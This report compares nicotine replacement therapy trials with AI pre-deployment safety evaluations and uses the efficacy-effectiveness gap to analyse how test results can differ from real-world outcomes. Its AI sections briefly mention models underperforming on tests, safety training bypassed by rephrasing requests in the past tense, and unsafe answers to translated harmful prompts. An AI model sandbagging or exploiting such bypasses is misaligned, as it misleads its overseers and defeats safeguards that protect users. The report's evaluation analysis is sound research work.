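# Nicotine replacement trials as a model for the gap between AI safety evaluations and real-world safety

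## What nicotine trials and AI safety evaluations each measure

Nicotine replacement therapy (NRT) supplies nicotine without smoke, through products such as patches, gum, lozenges, sprays and inhalators, to help people stop smoking. It temporarily replaces some of the nicotine a smoker got from cigarettes, which eases craving and withdrawal. In randomised trials, NRT raises the quit rate by roughly half. But surveys of smokers who buy the same products over the counter have found little or no benefit, and tobacco researchers disagree about which result to believe.

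Before a company releases a new AI model, it usually checks whether the model could help someone do serious harm, whether it misbehaves, and whether its safeguards hold. Any test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before release, whether run by the developer or by outside testers, is a pre-deployment evaluation. Many people suspect that models look safer in these evaluations than they prove to be in use. Nicotine replacement trials are an appealing comparison because researchers have argued for years about what causes a similar gap there. The two kinds of test are less alike than they look, and how far the comparison holds depends on what each one measures.

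### Efficacy and effectiveness

In medicine, efficacy is how well something works under the controlled conditions of a trial or test, and effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary use. The efficacy-effectiveness gap is the difference between the two. In a 1999 BMJ article, *Can it work?*, Haynes expressed efficacy as the question "Can it work?" and effectiveness as "Does it work in practice?", and added that almost all clinical trials assess efficacy. These trials typically enrol carefully diagnosed patients who have no other serious illness and are likely to follow the treatment.

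The distinction goes back at least to the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane, who drew it in the early 1970s using different terms. Cochrane wrote "effectiveness" for what later authors call efficacy, and "efficiency" for what they call effectiveness, as Heather (2014) points out in *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention*. According to *Why Only Efficiency, and Not Efficacy, Matters in Psychotherapy Practice*, he avoided "efficacy" simply because he disliked the word. Usage is still inconsistent. The standard review of NRT trials, *Nicotine replacement therapy versus control for smoking cessation* (2018), states that it aims to determine "effectiveness", although most of the evidence it pools concerns efficacy in the modern sense.

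A trial can be both randomised and realistic. Schwartz and Lellouch distinguished explanatory trials, which aim to increase understanding, from pragmatic trials, which aim to inform a decision. Pragmatic trials are randomised but run under the conditions of ordinary services. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* summarises their example of a drug that patients take for 30 days to make a tumour more sensitive to radiotherapy. In an explanatory trial, the control patients also wait 30 days before radiotherapy, so that only the drug differs. In a pragmatic trial, they start radiotherapy at once, as they would in a clinic. Patients given the drug could do better than the control patients in the explanatory trial but worse in the pragmatic one, where the drug's benefit has to outweigh the month's delay.

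People also use the gap to explain results before they have shown that it exists. When three large trials of brief advice to patients, two of them on heavy drinking, found no benefit, one commentator concluded that an efficacious treatment had not worked in real clinics. Heather objected that most of the earlier, favourable trials may already have taken place in ordinary practice. If so, there was no drop from laboratory to clinic to explain, and the lack of benefit was more likely due to poor delivery of the advice in large, complicated trials.

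### How a cessation trial produces its number

Placebo-controlled trials of NRT usually recruit volunteers from quit-smoking clinics, callers to telephone quitlines, patients of general practitioners and visitors to websites about stopping, according to the public health researcher Simon Chapman in *How we study quitting smoking*. The trial then randomly assigns each volunteer to real NRT or a placebo that looks the same. Randomisation gives every trait that might affect quitting, including traits nobody has thought to record, an equal chance of landing in either group. Ideally the trial is also double-blind, meaning neither the participants nor the staff know who is receiving nicotine.

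The researchers then wait, because smokers relapse so often that success rates measured at the end of treatment are badly inflated. The 2018 review therefore based its main analysis on abstinence at six months or later. Participants may also lie about quitting to please the people who tried to help them, so many trials ask for a breath or saliva sample. Carbon monoxide in the breath indicates recent smoking. Saliva contains cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine that stays in the body for days, although anyone still chewing nicotine gum will have it too. The reviewers used the strictest definition of abstinence that each trial offered, and chemically checked figures where available.

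The counts below are invented, but they have the shape of a typical result.

| Group | Quit at six months | Still smoking | Total | Quit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRT | 160 | 840 | 1,000 | 16% |
| Placebo | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

There are three common ways to compare the rows. The absolute difference is 16% minus 10%, or 6 percentage points, which means 60 extra quitters for every 1,000 people who received NRT. The risk ratio divides one rate by the other, giving 16/10 = 1.6. Statisticians use "risk" for the probability of any event, including a good one such as quitting. The odds ratio divides quitters by non-quitters in each group, then divides one result by the other, giving (160/840) / (100/900), or about 1.71. For both ratios, 1 means no difference.

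Ratios don't show how many people are affected. If only 16 people per thousand had quit with NRT and 10 without it, the risk ratio would still be 1.6 and the odds ratio would fall to 1.61, but NRT would have produced 6 extra quitters instead of 60. In the 2018 review, the risk ratio for quitting is 1.55 and the odds ratio for chest pains or palpitations is 1.88. The second ratio looks worse than it is because those symptoms were rare in both groups.

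### What testers examine in an AI model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (how it tends to behave). A capability evaluation might test whether the model can answer expert questions about viruses or break into a computer network. A propensity evaluation puts the model in many ordinary or awkward situations and counts how often it, for example, deceives a user or takes a forbidden shortcut.

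Testers also examine safeguards, the refusals and filters that are supposed to stop a capable model from giving dangerous help. They usually do this by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model with prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers. Companies that publish safety frameworks commonly evaluate a model's capabilities before adding safeguards, then assess the remaining risk, often with red-teaming.

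These tests call for different conditions. A capability evaluation should elicit the model's best performance, since a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. This is close to Haynes's "Can it work?", except that a high score is a reason for concern. Ideal conditions make a medicine look more effective, but they make a model look more dangerous than it may be with an ordinary user. A propensity evaluation works best when the situations resemble real use, and a safeguard evaluation needs attackers at least as determined as those the model will face after release.

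### A contrast and a rate

An NRT trial measures the difference in quit rates between people given NRT and people given a placebo. Researchers know from the placebo group that about 100 of the 160 people who quit with NRT in the table would have quit anyway. Subtracting the placebo group's quit rate removes the effect of anything that acts equally on both groups, such as a tax rise on cigarettes or the attention of friendly trial staff.

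Most AI evaluations measure a rate without a comparison group. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put harmful requests from a standard benchmark to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and used another model to label the answers safe or unsafe. In English, 0 of 75 answers were unsafe. When the same requests were machine-translated into five other languages, 35 of 375 were unsafe. Without the equivalent of a placebo group, the choice of prompts directly affects the rate. In a drug trial, an unusual set of volunteers can raise the quit rate in both groups and leave the risk ratio about the same.

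Harm rates are still useful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a formula that uses a harm rate, a sample size and a stated standard of evidence to determine whether a test supports a given safety claim and, if it doesn't, how large the test would have to be. Testers can also run a new model and its predecessor on the same prompts to see which does better, though this doesn't show whether the prompts resemble what users will type.

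Uplift trials are the exception, because they make the same kind of comparison as an NRT trial. In the design described in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without an AI model and compare how they perform. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, includes a warning that people in the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours or come across AI-generated text through an ordinary search engine. A similar problem can arise in NRT trials, since a smoker given placebo gum can buy nicotine gum at a pharmacy, although STREAM contrasts AI trials with pharmaceutical trials on this point. In both settings, this outside use shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Even without this problem, a trial of AI in medicine supports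 a claim only about the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that the researchers tested, according to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026).

The other large difference is that an NRT trial tests for a benefit, while an AI safety evaluation tests for harm. The US Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress, compared testing for benefit with testing for harm in a 1978 chapter, *The Concepts of Efficacy and Safety*. Researchers who test for a benefit know what they are looking for, hope to find it in a large share of patients, and often see it soon. Harms may be of any kind, affect only a small minority, and take years to appear. Tests of thalidomide as a sleeping pill found no major ill effects before it went on sale, but nobody had tested its effects on a fetus.

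According to the same chapter, a treatment without efficacy cannot be effective. The benefit seen under good conditions is therefore a rough upper limit on the benefit in ordinary use. If NRT failed in the best-run trials, nobody would expect it to work for people who buy it in a supermarket. Testing sets no such limit on harm, because a model that gives no dangerous answers in testing may give some in real use, which includes people and requests that the testers never considered.

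### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that an AI model's performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. They give three reasons. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to. On multiple-choice questions, for instance, a model can find the right answer by a shortcut, and in some experiments models have performed below their ability during tests. Second, a model with good scores may still behave badly with real users. In one study they cite, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a model can fail. Researchers got past the safety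 training of some models just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

Saying that tests do "not reliably predict" real-world results is a weaker claim than saying that they make models look too safe. Elsewhere in the same report, Bengio and colleagues observe that tests often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice. A model that is less useful than its scores suggest may also be less useful to a criminal, so tests may overstate the danger too. The claim that models look safer in tests than in use therefore needs its own evidence.

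Researchers have already applied the medical vocabulary to AI. In *AI model transferability in healthcare*, Wiesenfeld, Aphinyanaphongs and Nov (2022) used the phrase "efficacy–effectiveness gap" for prediction models in hospitals, after three years of observation, interviews and surveys in one hospital system. One of their models flagged Covid patients at risk of getting worse, and a team of nurses who monitored such patients acted on its output. A hospital without that team would need someone else to act on the predictions, however accurate they were. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, similarly contrasts technical efficacy with real-world effectiveness. One system in the review spotted far more missing diagnoses than usual practice did, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts and the quality of care did not measurably improve.

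Both works concern whether AI delivers a benefit. On safety, *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) draws general lessons from older fields of testing, and Gaikwad comes closest to this report's approach by comparing red-teaming with drug trials that left out women. No published work appears to compare NRT trials with AI evaluations, so this report makes its own comparison, which needs to be justified.

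### Splitting the gap into parts

Some notation helps to keep the causes apart. Let T be the true effect under test conditions and F the true effect in practice. Nobody observes either directly. What researchers have are estimates, T* from the test and F* from the field. The apparent gap is T* − F*, and adding and subtracting T and F gives

T* − F* = (T* − T) + (T − F) + (F − F*)

This is true by arithmetic for any numbers. T* − T is bias within the test, meaning that the result is wrong even for the test's own conditions, perhaps because participants guessed who had the placebo or because disappointing trials were never published. It also includes chance error in a small sample. T − F is the difference due to conditions, where the result is correct for the test setting but practice involves other people, less support or a longer period. F − F* is bias in the field estimate, which arises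 when researchers mismeasure results in ordinary use.

For NRT, the effect is the number of extra quitters per 100 smokers. For an AI model, it is the number of conversations per 10,000 in which the model behaves acceptably, so in both cases a positive gap means the result was better in the test than in the real world. All the figures are again invented.

| | NRT: extra quitters per 100 | AI model: acceptable conversations per 10,000 |
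|---|---|---|
| Test estimate, T* | 6 | 9,990 |
| True effect under test conditions, T | 5 | 9,980 |
| True effect in practice, F | 3 | 9,950 |
| Field estimate, F* | 1 | 9,970 |
| Bias within the test, T* − T | 1 | 10 |
| Difference of conditions, T − F | 2 | 30 |
| Bias in the field estimate, F − F* | 2 | −20 |
| Apparent gap, T* − F* | 5 | 20 |

NRT helps 3 smokers in 100 outside the trial, half the trial's estimate of 6. The survey's estimate of 1 makes it look as if most of the benefit disappears, but 2 points of that 5-point drop are survey error. In the AI column, measurement error makes the gap look smaller instead. The developer's monitoring misses 20 bad conversations in every 10,000, so the gap looks like 20 when the test estimate is really 40 too high. A small apparent gap can therefore be a sign of poor monitoring.

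For risk ratios, the parts multiply instead of adding: T*/F* = (T*/T) × (T/F) × (F/F*). In either form, T* and F* alone don't determine how much each part contributes to the gap, because many values of T and F fit the same two estimates. Separating the parts requires other evidence, such as a pragmatic trial or a check on how accurately people remember their attempts to quit.

Of the three reasons Bengio and colleagues give, faulty benchmarks are a bias within the test. The poor match between scores and behaviour with real users and the failures that testers did not foresee both come mostly from differences between test conditions and real use. None of the three reasons concerns errors in measuring what happens in real use. Such errors are a large part of the nicotine dispute, because surveys compare smokers who chose NRT with smokers who did not. If more heavily addicted smokers are likelier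 to buy patches, the patches will look useless even where they help. Epidemiologists call this distortion confounding by indication.

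## How large the nicotine replacement gap is

The comparison with AI evaluations depends on how much of the nicotine gap is real. If NRT works as well outside trials as in them and surveys have missed the effect, the problem lies in how people measure results once a product is on sale, and there is little reason to distrust the tests done beforehand. Both the trial and survey estimates need checking, though the trial estimates are more settled.

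### The trial estimate

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, issued its current review of NRT trials, *Nicotine replacement therapy versus control for smoking cessation*, in 2018. The review pooled 133 trials with 64,640 participants, who wanted to quit and typically smoked at least 15 cigarettes a day. Its risk ratio of 1.55 has a narrow 95% confidence interval (a range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.49 to 1.61. Estimates for single products range from 1.49 for gum, based on 56 trials, to 2.02 for nasal spray, based on only four.

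The reviewers judged most of the trials to be at high or unclear risk of bias, but the result did not change significantly when they kept only the trials at low risk. They rated the evidence as high quality. They concluded that NRT raises the quit rate by 50% to 60% "regardless of setting", and that its relative benefit hardly depends on how much extra support people get.

If that is right, a smoker who buys patches in a supermarket should benefit too. But West, Raw and colleagues (2015), in *Health‐care interventions to promote and assist tobacco cessation*, point out that the trials in Cochrane's NRT review all involved some contact with a health professional. Such trials can show that NRT's relative effect is the same with a lot of counselling as with a little, but not what happens with none.

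No newer version has replaced the 2018 review, and Cochrane's online summary, *Can nicotine replacement therapy (NRT) help people quit smoking?*, still describes evidence up to July 2017. Cochrane reviewers have since re-estimated the effect of NRT as part of larger projects, and their figures are lower. *Pharmacological and electronic cigarette interventions for smoking cessation in adults* (Lindson, Theodoulou and colleagues, 2023) combined 319 trials of the main stop-smoking drugs and e-cigarettes in a network meta-analysis, which uses indirect comparisons as well as direct ones. For example, trials of patches against placebo and trials of patches against the prescription drug varenicline together provide evidence on varenicline against placebo. The odds ratio for quitting was 1.37 for patches and 1.41 for fast-acting products such as gum. Where 6 smokers in 100 would quit anyway, that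 means two or three extra quitters in every 100.

At that base rate, an odds ratio of 1.37 is equivalent to a risk ratio of about 1.34, well below 1.55. Part of the drop may come from how the analysis splits treatments into components. Lindson and colleagues estimated the effect of tapering the nicotine dose separately and got an odds ratio of 1.14, based on weak evidence. If the two effects multiply, a patch with a tapered dose has an odds ratio of about 1.56 and a risk ratio of about 1.51, close to the older figure. A patch combined with a fast-acting product has a higher odds ratio, 1.93. Another Cochrane review, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, includes a risk ratio of 1.37 for a single NRT product, with a wide interval of 1.04 to 1.80.

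On the trial evidence, then, NRT raises the quit rate by somewhere between a third and a little over a half.

### How a constant ratio produces a smaller gain

Suppose NRT multiplies the quit rate by 1.55 everywhere. In a group where 10% would quit without it, 15.5% quit with it, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. In a group where only 3% would quit without it, 4.65% quit with it, a gain of 1.65 points. The second gain is 70% smaller, even though NRT multiplies the quit rate by the same amount in both groups. About 18 smokers must use NRT to produce one extra quitter in the first group, compared with about 61 in the second.

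*Effect of Mailing Nicotine Patches on Tobacco Cessation Among Adult Smokers* (Cunningham, Kushnir and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that 3% to 5% of smokers who try to quit unassisted succeed in the long term. Quit rates are higher in trials, even with a placebo. West and colleagues calculated from Cochrane's data that NRT adds an average of 6 percentage points compared with placebo. At a risk ratio of 1.55, this implies that about 11% of the placebo group quit. Trial participants want to stop, and many get counselling that would help them with or without nicotine. Cochrane's reviewers, quoted in *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Two Nicotine Replacement Treatment Delivery Models*, say that NRT produces a larger absolute gain when intensive support has already raised people's chances of quitting.

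When the effect is measured in extra quitters per 100, trials and practice would differ somewhat even if NRT worked equally well for ordinary smokers and volunteers. That difference is part of the difference in conditions, T − F.

Small gains are also hard to detect. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the quit rate from 10% to 15.5%. It needs about 2,100 per group to detect a rise from 3% to 4.65%.

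### What the English surveys found

The largest recent survey, *Prevalence of Popular Smoking Cessation Aids in England* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), covered 25,094 people who had smoked in the past year and had made at least one serious attempt to quit. They were interviewed between 2006 and 2024 for the Smoking Toolkit Study, which surveys a new representative sample of about 1,700 people in England every month. Each person reported which aids they had used in their latest attempt and whether they were still not smoking.

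About a quarter had bought NRT over the counter, making it the most common aid over the whole period. When interviewed, 13.5% of these people were still abstinent, compared with 15.0% of people with prescribed NRT and 18.0% of people who had used no aid. At face value, NRT seems to make quitting harder.

Confounding by indication can produce this pattern. In the invented example below, NRT raises the quit rate by half among both less and more addicted smokers, but most people who choose it are more addicted.

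| | Less addicted | More addicted | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used NRT | 60 of 200 quit (30%) | 72 of 800 quit (9%) | 132 of 1,000 quit (13.2%) |
| Did not use NRT | 160 of 800 quit (20%) | 12 of 200 quit (6%) | 172 of 1,000 quit (17.2%) |

NRT users do better in both of the first two columns. They do worse in the last column because most of them would have found quitting hard with or without NRT.

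Survey researchers try to correct for this with statistical adjustment, which in effect compares people within columns. When Jackson and colleagues adjusted only for the other aids that people had used, the odds ratio for success was 0.70 for over-the-counter NRT and 0.82 for prescribed NRT. When they also adjusted for strength of urges to smoke, age, gender, social position and several features of the attempt, such as whether the person had planned it, the odds ratios rose to 1.03 and 1.33 respectively.

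The adjustment therefore multiplied the first figure by about 1.5 and the second by about 1.6. Those corrections are as large as the benefit found in trials, so any conclusion from the survey depends heavily on how good the adjustment is. Over-the-counter NRT could have an effect as large as the one in the 2018 review only if the remaining confounding were at least as strong as all the confounding Jackson and colleagues removed. Somewhat weaker confounding would be enough to match the lower figures in the network meta-analysis.

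An odds ratio near 1 can mean either that there is no difference or that the data are too limited to show one. To tell which, Jackson and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses. These were that over-the-counter NRT made no difference to success, and that it multiplied the odds of success by around 1.5. The result was 0.22, so the data were about 4.5 times as likely under the first hypothesis. By convention, a value below one third counts as evidence for no difference. But the Bayes factor was based on the adjusted figures, so it doesn't account for any confounding that the adjustment missed.

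One weakness is the measure of addiction. People rated their current urges to smoke when they were interviewed, after they had tried to quit. Someone who quit months ago may have weak urges because they quit, so the rating may be a poor guide to how addicted they were before.

Jackson, Kock and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world effectiveness of smoking cessation aids*, had already tried to fix this. They took smokers from the same survey, recorded their urges to smoke at a first interview, and phoned them 12 months later to ask about any attempt to quit since then. They analysed 1,045 people who had tried to quit, of whom 168 had bought NRT over the counter and 102 had got it on prescription. The table shows their results beside those from 2025, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

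| Study and source of NRT | Still abstinent | Odds ratio adjusted for other aids only | Odds ratio after full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, over the counter | 13.5% | 0.70 | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.15) |
| 2025, on prescription | 15.0% | 0.82 | 1.33 (1.12 to 1.58) |
| 2022, over the counter | 24.4% | 0.57 | 0.71 (0.47 to 1.08) |
| 2022, on prescription | 26.5% | 0.60 | 0.88 (0.52 to 1.51) |

Even when researchers measured addiction before the quit attempt, they found no clear benefit from over-the-counter NRT. Jackson and colleagues called both of the 2022 results for NRT inconclusive, because the data were consistent with either a small benefit or none. But the upper end of the interval for over-the-counter NRT was 1.08, below every trial estimate. Jackson and colleagues also describe an earlier study of the same kind, in which people who bought NRT over the counter had an odds ratio of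 0.68.

The follow-up design also has a serious problem, since only 15.6% of the smokers took part in the second interview. A third of those who had tried to quit said they were abstinent, about twice the share in the 2025 survey. Jackson and colleagues suggest that successful quitters were more willing to answer the phone, or that people had forgotten failed attempts. The 2022 study measures addiction better, but its sample is less representative than the 2025 study's.

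### Randomised trials in ordinary conditions

A pragmatic trial avoids confounding by indication because researchers randomly choose who is offered NRT. Three such trials provide evidence about the gap, but their results conflict.

The first trial took place on England's national quitline, a telephone service for people who want to stop smoking. In *Effect of offering different levels of support and free nicotine replacement therapy*, Ferguson, Docherty and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 2,591 callers who had agreed to set a quit date. They offered half of them six weeks of free NRT on top of the usual support.

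Cunningham and colleagues tested something closer to buying patches in a shop. They phoned random numbers across Canada and interviewed smokers about their habit, asking among other things whether they would be interested in free nicotine patches if these were available. They then randomly chose 500 of the interested smokers and posted them a five-week supply with a covering letter but no counselling. The 499 people in the control group heard nothing more about patches and did not know that anyone else had received them.

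The third trial, published in 2007, enrolled 4,614 callers to Oregon's state quitline. The researchers offered free patches to some callers but not others, and combined this with three levels of telephone counselling, from a single 15-minute call to a programme of up to five calls.

| Trial and measure | With offer of NRT | Without offer | Difference in percentage points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
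| Ferguson and colleagues, own report at 6 months | 17.7% | 20.1% | −2.4 | 0.88 |
| Same trial, confirmed by breath test | 6.6% | 9.4% | −2.8 | 0.70 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, own report at 6 months | 7.6% | 3.0% | +4.6 | 2.5 |
| Same trial, confirmed by saliva test | 2.8% | 1.0% | +1.8 | 2.8 |
| Oregon, one brief call, own report at 12 months | 17% | 12% | +5 | 1.4 |
| Oregon, up to five calls, own report at 12 months | 21% | 14% | +7 | 1.5 |

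Ferguson and colleagues randomised an offer of NRT, and the control group could get the same products elsewhere, so the English result is not as clear a failure for NRT as it looks. NAQC's *Implications for North American Quitlines of a Recent Study on NRT* (2012), a position statement from the association of quitlines in the United States and Canada, stresses that smokers in England could already get NRT free or at fairly low cost. According to West and colleagues, the two groups differed little in how much NRT they used. A follow-up letter about the trial, *Does use of ‘non-trial’ cessation support help explain the lack of effect*, asks whether callers without the offer had found other help.

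Offering NRT changes the quit rate by roughly the extra share of people who use it because of the offer, multiplied by how much it raises each user's chance of quitting. If 75% of one group and 65% of the other used NRT, and it raised each user's chance of quitting by 5 percentage points, the quit rates would differ by only half a point. Ferguson and colleagues' figures for self-reported quitting are compatible with any difference between about −5.4 and +0.6 points, which rules out a large benefit from the offer but not a half-point gain.

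The quit rate confirmed by breath tests was lower in the group offered free NRT, and the difference is statistically significant. This may not mean that the offer made people less likely to quit, because the tests confirmed 37% of claimed quitters in that group and 47% in the other. Either more false claims or poorer turnout for the tests in the group with the offer would produce that pattern.

In the Oregon trial, offering NRT raised the odds of being abstinent a year later by a factor of 1.58, almost as much as in clinical trials. The proportional gain was similar at all three levels of counselling, which supports Cochrane's claim that the relative effect of NRT does not depend on support. But every caller had at least one conversation with a trained counsellor, so the trial did not test NRT on its own. The researchers lost touch with 31% of the callers and counted them as smokers. When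 they instead estimated the missing results from the callers' characteristics, the odds ratio fell to 1.30.

Differences in access may explain much of the conflict between the English and Oregon results, because offering NRT can only help smokers who would otherwise have gone without it. NAQC accepted the English finding for England but advised North American quitlines to keep supplying NRT, because smokers in North America could not get it free elsewhere.

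The Canadian trial is the best evidence that NRT can work without counselling, but it is weaker evidence of how well NRT works. Saliva tests confirmed only 19 quitters, because many people did not return a sample and over a quarter of the returned samples had evaporated. Everyone in the trial had said they would use free patches within a week, and no one had to pay for them. There was also no placebo, so part of the gain may have come from the encouragement of receiving a parcel.

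The trial's risk ratio of 2.5 is hard to trust because of its sample size. With 500 people in each group and 3% quitting unaided, only a gain of about 2.5 percentage points or more would have been statistically significant. If the true gain was 1.65 points, as a constant risk ratio of 1.55 implies, any statistically significant result would have overestimated it. Cunningham and colleagues note that the ratio was high because so few people in the control group quit, and that the absolute gain was smaller than in clinical trials of patches.

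### The case for a real gap and the case against the surveys

In 2002 John Pierce and Elizabeth Gilpin reported from surveys in California that NRT users no longer had an advantage in long-term quitting once the products went on sale over the counter. Raoul Walsh later argued that the trials of over-the-counter NRT had too many methodological weaknesses to show that it works for ordinary buyers. Simon Chapman emphasises that trials give volunteers free products and regular contact with staff, which is very unlike the way most people stop smoking. These researchers see a great advantage in surveys, which cover the people who actually buy NRT.

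Ferguson and colleagues' trial tested the effect of offering NRT, which is different from the effect of using it. *Another Study Shows No Effect of NRT on Smoking Cessation* (2012), a post on a tobacco policy blog, therefore claims too much when it presents the trial as further evidence that NRT fails in real life.

Robert West, John Hughes and Saul Shiffman have argued that flawed surveys produce much of the gap. According to West and colleagues, several surveys that found no benefit did not adjust properly for addiction, even though the smokers who choose NRT are known to be more addicted. They prefer studies that follow smokers forward in time. Two large multinational studies of this kind, one published by West and Zhou in 2007, found benefits in line with the trials after adjusting for the main confounders. West also has a commercial interest, having done research and consultancy for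 makers of stop-smoking products, including NRT.

Forgetting may also distort surveys. A smoker who quit for two days may have forgotten the attempt by the end of the year, though perhaps less often if they bought patches. If so, surveys miss more of the failures among people who used nothing, which makes unaided quitting look more successful than it is. Jackson and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that forgetting could bias their results in this way if it differs between aids.

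The two sides disagree less about over-the-counter NRT than the dispute suggests. West and colleagues accept the English findings that NRT helped when a health professional supplied it and did not help when people bought it themselves. They conclude that NRT bought from a shop without support appears not to work. In the 2025 study, Jackson and colleagues suggest that people who buy NRT without advice may use too little of it or use it incorrectly.

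The main evidence against that conclusion is the Canadian trial, published the following year. Hughes, Shiffman and colleagues had already pooled trials of over-the-counter NRT in 2003. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, those trials included 3 to 10 visits to researchers or pharmacists, which is more attention than a customer gets when buying NRT in a shop.

### How much of the gap is established

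The table compares the English survey's fully adjusted odds ratios with those from the network meta-analysis to check whether the survey also gives low figures for other stop-smoking aids.

| Aid | Lindson and colleagues, trials | Jackson and colleagues, 2025 survey | Survey figure divided by trial figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-cigarettes with nicotine | 2.37 | 1.95 | 0.82 |
| Varenicline | 2.33 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
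| Prescribed NRT | 1.37 to 1.41 | 1.33 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Over-the-counter NRT | 1.37 to 1.41 | 1.03 | 0.73 to 0.75 |

The survey figures are about a fifth lower than the trial figures for e-cigarettes and varenicline, and about a quarter lower for over-the-counter NRT. NRT may therefore stand out mainly because its benefit in the trials was smaller to begin with. Reducing its odds ratio by a quarter leaves almost no benefit, whereas a large benefit remains for varenicline after the smaller reduction.

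This pattern would appear if the survey understated the effect of every aid, because of leftover confounding or forgotten quit attempts, or if every aid worked less well outside trials. Prescribed NRT fits neither explanation neatly, since it shows hardly any shortfall. Its users may have done better than they would have with a single product alone, because some combined a patch with a fast-acting product or received professional advice.

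The odds ratios are easier to judge when converted to numbers of people. If 10 smokers in 100 would quit unaided, the trial estimates correspond to 3 to 5.5 extra quitters per 100. The 2025 survey figure for prescribed NRT corresponds to about 3. That leaves little or no gap if the lower trial estimate is right, and a gap of at most about 2.5 quitters per 100 if the higher one is.

For over-the-counter NRT, the survey figure corresponds to 0.3 extra quitters per 100, and even the top of its confidence interval corresponds to only 1.3. The apparent gap is about 3 to 5 quitters per 100. If the survey understates every odds ratio by a fifth, the true benefit is nearer 2.5 extra quitters per 100, and the real gap is between about half a quitter and 3 quitters per 100. That correction is a guess, but the Canadian trial also makes a benefit of zero unlikely for people who receive patches. There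 is good evidence that NRT helps people who buy it themselves less than the trials suggest, but not that the benefit disappears.

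## Who pays for the test and what gets reported

Companies that sell nicotine patches and gum supported many of the trials in which the products worked. If their involvement inflated the results, part of the gap between trial and real-world results comes from error in the trials, not from a failure of NRT in ordinary use. AI developers are even more directly involved in testing their products, since they run most of the pre-deployment evaluations of their own models.

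### Trials with and without industry support

In *The impact of pharmaceutical company funding on results of randomized trials*, Etter, Burri and colleagues (2007) divided the trials in Cochrane's NRT review by source of funding. They kept only the gum and patch trials because there were too few independent trials of the newer products to compare. That left 90 trials with about 34,000 participants. They found evidence of industry support in 49 and counted the other 41 as independent, though that group would include any trial with unreported industry support.

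| | Industry-supported | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 49 | 41 |
| Gum trials | 18 | 34 |
| Patch trials | 31 | 7 |
| Average number of participants | 479 | 268 |
| Trials with a statistically significant result | 25 (51%) | 9 (22%) |
| Pooled odds ratio for quitting (95% confidence interval) | 1.90 (1.67 to 2.16) | 1.61 (1.43 to 1.80) |

Trial size could explain some of the large difference in significant results, because industry trials were larger, and larger trials reach significance more often even when the treatment works equally well. If NRT raises the quit rate from 10% to 15.5%, a trial with 479 people has about a 44% chance of a significant result and a trial with 268 people about a 27% chance, which is not far from the actual rates of 51% and 22%. Etter and colleagues report that trial characteristics did not explain the difference, but the pooled odds ratios are still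 a better guide than a count of significant results.

The odds ratios differ less. If 10 smokers in 100 would quit with a placebo, an odds ratio of 1.90 means about 7 extra quitters and 1.61 means about 5. If funding made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time (p = 0.058). That suggests funding matters, but it falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

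Most of the industry trials tested patches and most of the independent ones tested gum, so the product tested might partly explain the difference in their results. The difference persisted when Etter and colleagues adjusted for basic trial characteristics. A later paper, *Study Characteristics Influence the Efficacy of Substance Abuse Treatments* (Klemperer, Hughes and Naud, 2018), analyzed 44 gum trials and 37 patch trials separately and found larger odds ratios with industry funding for each product. Funding was one of 15 characteristics it considered. Together, these accounted for only 12% of the variation in odds ratios among patch trials and 16% among gum trials, after adjustment for differences in the medication. Most of the variation between trials therefore comes from other sources, including chance.

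### Looking for missing trials

Industry funding could raise the pooled result through publication bias, in which favourable results are more likely to be published than unfavourable ones. Small trials are the most vulnerable. Suppose again that NRT raises the quit rate from 10% to 15.5%, and that a trial has 100 people in each group. The measured gain would have to be at least about 9 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the trial would have only about a one in five chance of finding a gain that large. If companies published only their significant small trials, readers would see gains of about 9 points or more from a treatment that adds 5.5.

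Researchers look for this pattern with a funnel plot. Each trial is a dot, placed from left to right by the size of its effect and from bottom to top by its precision. Large trials cluster near the true effect at the top, while small ones scatter widely at the bottom because chance affects them more. If every trial is published, the dots form a roughly symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small trials with little or no effect are missing, the funnel's bottom left corner is empty.

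Etter and colleagues found clear asymmetry in the plot of industry trials and none in the plot of independent ones. They then corrected for missing trials by imputation, adding estimated results for trials nobody has seen. The usual method takes each small trial on the right of the plot that has no match on the left, adds its mirror image there, and pools all the results again. The correction lowered the industry odds ratio from 1.90 to 1.64, almost the same as the 1.61 from independent trials. The odds ratio for all 90 trials fell from 1.73 to 1.62.

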